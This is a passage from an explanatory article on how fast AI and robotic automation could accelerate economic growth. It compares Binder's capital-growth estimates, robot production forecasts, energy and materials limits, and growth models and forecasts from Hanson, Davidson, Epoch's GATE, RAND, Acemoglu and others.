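Energy output does not average 70% annual growth in any of these doublings. With no lag and no limit on saving, it would do so in the third doubling, which would take 1.1 years. With 50% saving and a half-year lag, energy output has quadrupled after 6.6 years but is still growing at only about 35% a year. Going from ordinary growth to 20% or 30% a year therefore looks much easier than going from there to 70%.

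Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further gain in this model, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Breaking up buildings and machines for their parts doesn't help much. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of this is housing, shops and hospitals in use, and even very efficient recycling would save only a few months. Running equipment for longer hours helps more. If equipment ran only as much as it does today, the first doubling would take 4.3 years instead of 2.4, even without construction lags.

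Binder also has a simpler model, in which investors build a separate automated economy next to the existing one. Its capital K grows according to

dK/dt = gK + sY,

where Y is the existing economy's output and s is the share of it that investors put in every year. If s is 13%, roughly what Americans invest in physical capital now, total output doubles in about five years. If s is only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve.

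The difference is small because the automated economy soon supplies nearly all its own investment. Each halving of s delays its growth by about one doubling time, or roughly a year, and going from 13% to 0.1% takes seven halvings. A few investors could therefore start the process without a national programme. As with a smaller AI sector, the rise in growth would begin later but take no longer.

### Complete automation from the first day

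Binder starts the transition on a day when AI can do every job in industry but hardly any robots exist. He leaves out the time needed to work out how to run an automated steelworks and persuade its owners to build one. He acknowledges that investors may be slow to start and that early construction may take longer than he assumes. But an economy close to full automation would probably already be making more robots, chips and electricity than today's does, which would shorten the transition.

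The estimates are also optimistic because they assume a planner. A company will build a power plant only if it expects customers for the electricity, and those customers may be waiting for the power plant before they build their factories. High prices would encourage both to invest, and Binder expects machinery and construction workers to become very expensive at first. He thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Still, companies can't coordinate as well as a planner who sees the whole economy, so Binder's 2.4 years is close to a lower limit for today's methods.

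In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect rapid growth to begin before robots take over physical work. In their first stage, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories copy themselves about once a year, an estimate that agrees with Binder's. Machines built at the scale of molecules eventually follow.

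Their first stage is harder to believe. A tenfold increase over four years means 78% growth a year while people still do the physical work. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* argues that with today's technology, multiplying the capital stock by ten would be far too expensive even over a decade. It cites South Korea, whose capital stock once grew by about 13.2% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 19 years. The paper adds that economics sets no limit on how productive future machines could be. Better instructions might make workers much more productive, but they would still need more machines and buildings, which people would have to build for several years.

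Binder's figures also describe physical output. He doesn't convert them into GDP, which could grow much more slowly as machines became cheap. His figures don't depend on AI replacing babysitters or lawyers, because an economy can build factories without them.

The choice of American data matters less. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 countries. Without Britain and Ireland, whose figures look unreliable, the average rate was 0.54, the same as the United States rate in those tables. Rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The comparison does not include China, which makes more robots and builds factories faster than any of the countries covered.

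Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought his work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but did very little to show how likely it was. That seems right, because we can use the tables to rule out a growth rate as too high, but not to predict whether people would build an economy that grows as fast as the tables allow.

### How many robots could manufacturers build?

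Denain and Rivière start from robots now in production. They leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion, so their estimates suit the early years better than Binder's do.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
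| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The current trend for humanoid robots is a poor guide to how fast they could multiply. Doubling from a few thousand is easier than doubling from a million, and most buyers today want them for research or publicity. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonee Wise, formerly of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says demand is a bigger problem than production. If AI made humanoids useful enough to replace workers, the demand problem would largely disappear.

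To estimate what would happen then, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand. US fighter plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on world production of small military drones, raising its annual growth from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge would let established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months.

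The scarcest parts in humanoid robots are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. If humanoid makers bought the whole world supply, they could build about 500,000 robots a year, some 30 times the output of 2025. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful. Reducer production should be easier to expand than chip production, since it doesn't require clean rooms or nanometre accuracy.

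If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible and anything above 15 million very optimistic. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

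In Binder's transition model, there are more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The four-year figure is roughly compatible with production reaching 5–10 million robots a year after three years. If production then kept doubling annually, the world would have made about 14–29 million robots by the end of the fourth year. If production reached only 1.5–3 million a year after three years, the total would be 4–9 million.

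Even 10 million humanoid robots, each working enough hours to replace four people, would initially add only about 1% to the world's workforce. Their effect on growth would depend on how quickly robot production could keep doubling after that, and on how many of them worked in factories that made more robots.

### Oil, copper and electricity

An economy that ends the decade 15 or 55 times larger can't run on oil. People have used about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that building another capital stock as large as today's would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel used in the meantime. Building four more would take 2,500–3,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning that much of either would severely damage the climate.

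Replacing these fuels slows growth because solar panels, batteries and reactors need a lot of capital. The rates below are for round-the-clock operation and exclude construction time.

| Energy supply, at costs projected for 2030 | Continuous rate | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 120% |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 97% |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 65% |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 57% |

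With either nuclear power or solar and batteries, growth stays below 70% even without counting construction delays. Binder's main estimate of 80% a year is more optimistic about energy. It represents the change of fuels by doubling mining and fossil fuel costs, which only lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Four hours of batteries wouldn't last through a night, although factories could do some of their most energy-hungry work at midday and a real grid would combine several sources.

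Metals are a smaller problem. Copper is the common metal in tightest supply, since mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy with twice as much capital would need to mine about as much again. Binder estimates that each tonne would then take 1.4 times as much mining equipment as now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times larger. Beyond that, most of the remaining copper is in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper they use with aluminium, which is plentiful but makes cables and motors bulkier. Since metal mining is a small industry, Binder finds that these extra costs lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

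### Chips, permits and land

Some readers of the series expected factories for advanced chips to be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity can make up for long delays. But he hadn't studied the question in detail, and he conceded that his tables might not show a chip shortage because they group chips into a larger industry.

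A shortage of one product may not show up in the tables, because they average over all the products of an industry. If the world had plenty of ordinary chip factories but too few of the machines that print the most advanced chips, the average would not reveal the shortage. The speed of growth also depends on how much computing AI needs to do a worker's job. At Binder's central estimate, computing costs about $3,300 per worker replaced. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing, replacing each worker would cost more than $3 million, and Binder accepts that this could slow growth considerably until the software improved.

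Power companies already struggle with much slower growth than the scenario requires. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* describes hundreds of planned data centres that would each need more than 300 megawatts, often within two or three years, and finds no precedent in the industry's history. Suppliers and skilled workers are scarce, and regulators have to protect households from higher bills and power cuts. Robots could eventually relieve the shortage of workers, but permits would still take time.

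Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder thinks regulation could slow an automated economy but not stop it, since investors would move to another state or country. But a company that moves still has to find land and connect to a grid, and the place with the loosest rules may have few suppliers nearby.

The tables leave out land because industry can't produce it, but land would not run short soon. If solar farms average about 8 watts per square metre, they could supply all of today's American electricity from roughly 60,000 square kilometres, less than 1% of the country. After four doublings, they would cover about a tenth of the country. Residents would probably object long before then, and sites close to cities and power lines would fill up first.

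### Could better methods make growth faster?

In his main estimates, Binder assumes that firms keep using the production methods of 2017, which they chose because workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. Later in the series, he lets the methods change without assuming any new inventions.

Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Removing these and matching the fastest construction times ever achieved gives a growth rate of 0.88, or 141% a year. Firms could also manage every plant as well as the best ones, use more robots with simpler equipment, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years spends most of its life as a tiny part of the capital stock. With all these changes, the rate is about 1.28, or 260% a year.

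Older methods might help too. A steel mill in 1947 had many more workers than a modern one but far less machinery per tonne of steel. That became a disadvantage when wages rose, but it would be an advantage if robots were cheap. When Binder lets each of 97 products be made by the cheapest method used in the American economy at five dates between 1947 and 2017, and adds most of the earlier changes, the rate reaches about 1.7 to 1.8. Overall, he estimates a rate between 1 and 2, which means doubling every four to eight months.

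These higher rates are much less certain. The AI model Claude estimated how much engineers could cut the cost of each kind of machine or building, without data on actual redesigns. The fast construction times assume that regulators cause no delay. Binder also hasn't recalculated the effect of scarcer resources for the new methods. The faster methods can't help much at the start, because firms would first have to build the factories that use them.

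The maximum rate also determines how long the rise in growth takes. The table below uses the earlier model, which adds fast-growing AI output to constant human output, with the automated economy in place of the AI sector.

| Maximum rate | Annual growth at that rate | From 5% to 70% growth | From 5% to 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 57% | never | never |
| 0.56 | 75% | 9.4 years | never |
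| 0.59 | 80% | 7.8 years | never |
| 0.79 | 120% | 4.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.28 | 260% | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |

With a maximum rate of 0.59, the rise to 70% takes nearly eight years, but only if people consume almost none of the extra output. If they reinvested just half of it, growth would level off at about 33% a year. With a maximum rate of 1.28, an economy could consume half its output and still grow by about 90% a year. Growth of 70–100% therefore depends on either very high saving or methods considerably better than today's.

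## What do growth models and forecasters expect?

In the growth model that comes closest to the ten-year scenario, annual growth takes about six and a half years to rise from 5% to 100%. In other models where AI replaces people, peak growth ranges from 18% a year to unlimited. Most economists, however, expect AI to add less than two percentage points to annual growth, largely because they assume it will take over only a small share of work.

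### Hanson's machine workers

In 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a textbook growth model and let computers replace workers as well as help them. Computers do few jobs while they are expensive. Once they are cheap enough to compete with people, firms can add machine workers as fast as they can pay for them. When growth is steady, its continuous rate in this model is

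(a + h × n + c × p) / (1 − k − c).

Here, *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* is population growth and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponents *h*, *c* and *k* measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and all other capital. Hanson set *a* to 1%, *n* to 1.5% and *k* to 0.5, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years.

| What computers can do | h | c | Continuous rate | Annual growth |
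|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people only | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 4.4% |
| Most jobs, but people keep some | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 36% |
| Any job | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 57% |

Hanson gives the first and last rates as 4.3% and 45%, but these are continuous rates, and 0.45 compounds to 57% a year.

Growth rises partly because computers, which improve quickly, take over the role of labour, which grows slowly. The denominator also shrinks, because firms can turn extra output into extra workers, and this makes the result very sensitive to the exponents. If all three exponents are a fifth larger, the economy doubles in less than six months instead of 18. If computer prices halved every three years instead of every two, growth would peak at 37% a year.

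Hanson also worked out how long the change might take. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times larger in a job that is fairly hard to automate (harder than three-quarters of all jobs) than in one that is fairly easy (harder than only a quarter). The time machines need to go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% is then

(ln 3 + ln 3) / (0.22 + 0.35) ≈ 3.9 years.

The first ln 3 is the difference in advantage, and the second comes from the changing shares of jobs. The denominator adds growth in output per person, which Hanson put at 22% a year, to the rate at which computers get cheaper. This assumes fast growth in order to show that the change is fast, but the change would take just under six years even at 3% growth. The range of difficulty matters more than the growth rate. If people's advantage were a hundred times larger in the harder job, the change would take ten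 years even with 22% growth.

Hanson's model leaves out construction time and wear, so new machines start work at once and last forever. To be conservative, Hanson also keeps technology improving at a fixed pace, regardless of how many machines could do research. In a variant where firms learn from experience, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

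Hanson defended such rates by citing his projection from historical data. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but world output is still growing at about 3% a year. The failed forecast removes one of Hanson's reasons for taking 57% growth seriously, though it doesn't refute the model, which was separate from the projection.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

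Hanson assumed that machines would get cheaper at a steady pace. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, instead modeled how quickly AI would improve if investors spent heavily on it and AI did a growing share of the research. His median estimate was three years from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%.

Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. His best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible. The evidence for these estimates is thin. Comparing people and animals with different brain sizes suggests a gap of about 100 times, while comparing successive language models suggests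 about 100,000 times.

The rest of the calculation concerns how fast developers could cross that gap.

| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
| Full model, with people doing all the research | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI doing part of the research | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with different assumptions | 3 years |

In the simple calculation, developers gain a factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for their biggest training run. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from more spending, better chips and better algorithms, which together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. The middle 80% of the simulation runs range from about ten months to twelve and a half years. Davidson widened this range to between about four months and 20 years after informally allowing for delays and sudden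 breakthroughs.

Some of Davidson's inputs are now out of date. When he wrote, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, and he expected them to invest much more once they noticed its potential. In 2025, five American technology companies invested $412 billion, much of it in AI. Davidson also made the deliberately cautious assumption that algorithms would double in efficiency every two and a half years. Cunningham and his co-authors on recursive self-improvement assume that efficiency triples every year. Putting that rate into the simple sum cuts the eight years to about four. Both changes make the crossing faster, provided that recent progress in algorithms also helps with the hardest tasks.

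### Davidson's model and economic growth

Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects grow. Regulation or a shortage of equipment could hold back the effects for decades after the abilities arrive. But if more advanced AI is also quicker to adopt, growth could rise faster than the abilities do.

The model does include output, and the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give its median doubling times.

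| Years before AI can automate all tasks | Doubling time of gross world product | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

Interpolation between these figures puts growth at 5% about eight years before full automation of cognitive work, 20% about three years before, and 100% a little over one year before. The rise from 5% to 100% takes about six and a half years, and nearly five of those pass before growth reaches 20%. Each doubling time is a median over many runs, so this path may not match any single run.

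Output rises before AI can do every task because people move to the tasks it can't yet do. Davidson thinks that automating half of all tasks could raise output up to eightfold, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, output could rise at most 2.7-fold.

The fastest growth in the table probably can't last without a lot of construction. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI would raise output only about sixfold if the world had no more machines and buildings than before. That is about 2.6 doublings, which would take less than two years at 0.7 years each. After that, growth would depend on how quickly the economy could build more capital. Binder estimates that today's methods would allow growth of about 80% a year, even if everything were reinvested.

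Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which gives the longer version of the argument, also compares each doubling time of world output with the next. Davidson expected a couple of doublings to each be three or four times as fast as the one before, and later ones to be slightly less than twice as fast. A ten-year rise in which growth increases by a constant factor fits this well. Output currently doubles in about 24 years, and the next three doublings in such a rise would take roughly six years, two years and 1.3 years. History only partly supports this pattern, since each doubling between 1100 and 1913 was two to three times as fast as the last, but none since then has been even twice as fast.

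Davidson's main omission is the time firms need to adopt AI. The rise could take considerably longer if some industries adopted it much more slowly than others.

### GATE and the 25-trillion-dollar investment

Davidson sets rules for how quickly investment grows. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model built at Epoch AI, instead calculates the investment that would make people as well off as possible over time. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital. An increase in effective compute lets AI do more tasks and lets more copies of it run. This raises output, which gives the planner more to invest.

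With the standard settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI calls extremely unlikely. One reason growth rises so early is that the planner knows in advance how AI will develop and invests about $25 trillion in it in 2025. That is a quarter of world output and about sixty times what the five large American companies invested that year. Such an enormous investment could be worthwhile even if it automated work only a little sooner, because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year.

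Epoch added three obstacles to make the results more realistic: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over don't find other work. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% around full automation. The first two obstacles cut the initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%, so neither comes close to explaining why real investors spend so much less.

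Weak links hold growth back less in GATE than in some other models. GATE's standard settings imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. At that elasticity, if AI did half of all tasks at no cost and workers could move freely, output would rise 5.8-fold, roughly twice as much as with an elasticity of 0.3. Epoch reports that making weak links much more restrictive usually delays fast growth but doesn't prevent it.

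Other omissions could matter more. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that AI in the model can do any job, including cooking and construction, without anyone having to build robots. The model also leaves out regulation, competition between AI companies and shortages of training data. But it also assumes that AI doesn't improve technology outside its own field, which makes the results too cautious. Erdil and his co-authors left this effect out partly because, with many settings, technology would improve so fast that future consumption became infinite and the planner could no longer choose the best plan.

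GATE is poorly suited to dating a rise to 70–100% because it projects growth of two to twenty times the recent 3%, or about 6–60% a year, and its designers built it for the period before full automation. In Epoch's assessment, Potlogea and Ho find it hard to justify putting the probability that growth will exceed 30% a year this century below 1% or above 99%.

Davidson's model and GATE also aren't independent estimates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that both calculate the computing power needed for human-level AI in the same way and both estimate the gap between 20% and 100% automation. If more computing power didn't enable AI to do more jobs, both would be wrong.

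### Tools or agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme cases. In one, AI only helps people work. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and anyone with enough computing power can make more of them. Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 many times, with different assumptions about costs and investment.

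Annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher with AI agents than with AI that remains a tool, and the median difference is 2.6 points. With agents, the economy typically grows by 4–6% a year, about where the ten-year scenario starts. AI that remains a tool adds only about 0.2 points a year to normal growth.

A steady difference of 2.6 points in annual growth would make an economy with agents about 1.7 times as large as one without them after twenty years. The average in the simulations is 3.6 times, because in a few very fast runs the economy with agents ends up several orders of magnitude larger, or at least a thousand times. The difference in growth reaches 25 points or more by 2045 only if agents make up at least 90% of all researchers. If the number of human researchers stays the same, the total only doubles when agents make up half of it, but grows tenfold when they make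 up 90%.

The most important inputs are how much computing power one agent needs and what share of its income the economy spends on computing. Although Sytsma leaves out the cost of the transition and assumes that people have made the agents safe, in most runs the economy falls far short of doubling every year. Sytsma presents the two cases as limits for policymakers to consider, so the typical 4–6% is not a forecast.

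### Does faster automation raise the peak?

In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, tasks differ in how much computing they need, and AI takes over harder ones as it improves. According to Cunningham's collection of forecasts, growth in the model reaches about 18% a year if full automation takes 20 years, and 19% if it takes five, which doubles output every four years. Automating four times as fast therefore makes growth peak sooner but hardly raises the peak.

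That result is a useful check on the ten-year scenario, because very rapid progress in AI could shorten both the wait before growth rises and the rise itself without ever producing growth of 70%. Peak growth depends more on how fast the economy can make machines and how well they replace people, as in Binder's tables. In Korinek and Suh's main case, wages fall by about 85% even though everyone keeps a job, because machines can do the same work so cheaply.

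Economists who study full automation broadly agree that it would make growth much faster. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds much faster growth in several kinds of model, even if machines only produce goods and do no research. Economists disagree much more about how high growth would rise and how long that would take.

### Why most economists' forecasts are so low

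The lowest forecast in Cunningham's collection comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years. He starts from estimates that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within the decade. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, and labour accounts for a little over half of their total cost:

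0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071.

Later forecasts often use the same method. Researchers at the European Central Bank expect a gain of about 0.3 percentage points a year for the euro area, and an IMF team expects 0.2 for Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's 23% figure and puts the total gain at 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and get 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his result. Several of the lower forecasts share a formula and some of its inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

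The higher forecasts mostly rely on history. Aghion and Bunel also estimated that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched American computing in the late 1990s, and 1.3 if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about 1.5 points a year for a decade, starting once about half of businesses have adopted it. The Bank for International Settlements assumes the same increase and includes the extra investment it would encourage, which would leave GDP almost 30% higher after ten years.

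These forecasts assume much less capable AI than the growth models do. Goldman Sachs, for instance, excluded outdoor and physical work and counted only tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. If AI could soon do nearly everything, Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6% of tasks would be too low.

But more capable AI would not close the whole gap between the forecasts. If firms could profitably use AI for every task in the economy, with the same 27% saving, Acemoglu's formula would give a total gain of about 15%, or 1.4% a year for a decade. The formula counts savings on work the economy already does, and it is accurate only for small changes. It doesn't account for a workforce that doubles every year because factories keep producing more chips and robots. The IMF team limited its forecast to five years partly because the method doesn't capture AI's longer-term effects.

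### Forecasts from people who build AI

People who work on AI disagree about growth at least as much as economists do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that human-level AI could plausibly bring growth of about 5% a year, according to Sytsma. That is also the top of the range Moll and Imas consider reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years. Others expect far faster growth. Clark's colleague Sholto Douglas expects doublings of the economy in the 2030s, and Leopold Aschenbrenner expects growth of 30% or more a year.

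A growth model's output may differ from its designer's own forecast. Ege Erdil led the work on GATE, which gives growth of 30% by 2035 with its standard settings. But Cunningham quotes him as saying that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and that his "timelines for that kind of growth are longer." He does expect the economy to double every year eventually, but only after about 2045.

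### Disagreements about arrival and about length

The table compares the main estimates. Where a model doesn't give the time from 5% growth to peak growth, the last column shows what its figure measures.

| Source | Date | Peak growth | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 2001 | 57% a year | About 4, for machines to go from 25% to 75% of job types |
| Davidson | 2023 | Over 100% | About 6.5, from 5% to 100% |
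| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 1.5 points above normal | Lasts 10 years, after wide adoption |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.07 points above normal | Average over 10 years |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | 18–19% | 5 or 20, to full automation |
| *GATE*, standard settings | 2025 | 30% or more | About 10, from 2025 |
| Sytsma, most automated cases | 2025 | At least 25 points above the case with tools | 20, from 2025 |
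| Erdil | 2025 | 100% | About 20 until AI can do all remote work; length of the rise not given |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | 2026 | No limit | About 30, from 5% to 70% |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | 4–5% | Next 10 to 15 years |

Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about when AI will be able to do most work. Acemoglu's forecast covers a decade in which AI takes over less than 5% of tasks, so it has little bearing on growth after that point. Erdil and Douglas both expect the economy to double very quickly once AI is capable enough, but Douglas expects this to begin in the 2030s and Erdil probably a decade or more later.

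Growth takes six and a half years to rise from 5% to 100% in Davidson's model and about thirty years to reach 70% in Jones and Tonetti's. Machines eventually do all or nearly all the work in both models, so the difference comes from how quickly they take over the last tasks. In Davidson's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates a large share of cognitive tasks, and AI speeds up the next increase. In Jones and Tonetti's, machines improve at the pace of past computers, and people keep doing important tasks for decades.

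Evidence about AI's abilities bears on the first kind of disagreement. If AI soon did most office work well, Acemoglu's numbers would look wrong, but growth could still rise slowly, because hospitals, farms and building sites might take decades to automate. Physical industries that had capable AI and robots would provide better evidence of how long the rise would take. If even the first few of these industries took ten years to double their output, Davidson's path would be too fast.

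### A bet on 15% growth

Moll and Imas have bet that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Whether they win depends on when the rise in growth comes as well as how long it takes. On Davidson's median path, growth passes 15% almost four years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. If US GDP per person followed that path, Moll and Imas would lose only if full automation of cognitive work came by about 2037. The median date for full automation in Davidson's 2023 model was 2043, which would put 15% growth in 2039 and annual doubling in late 2041. They would already have won the bet by then, even if growth rose from 5% to 100% in less than seven years.

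A win would count against the earliest forecasts, including the path with 30% growth from 2028 that others derived from Aschenbrenner's writing. It wouldn't count against Erdil's forecast, because he doesn't expect AI to be able to do all remote work until more than a decade after the bet ends. A loss would be more informative, since US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But growth might have jumped to 15% because AI made many office tasks cheap at once, and it could fall back after a year or two, before anyone had built enough robots to keep it rising.
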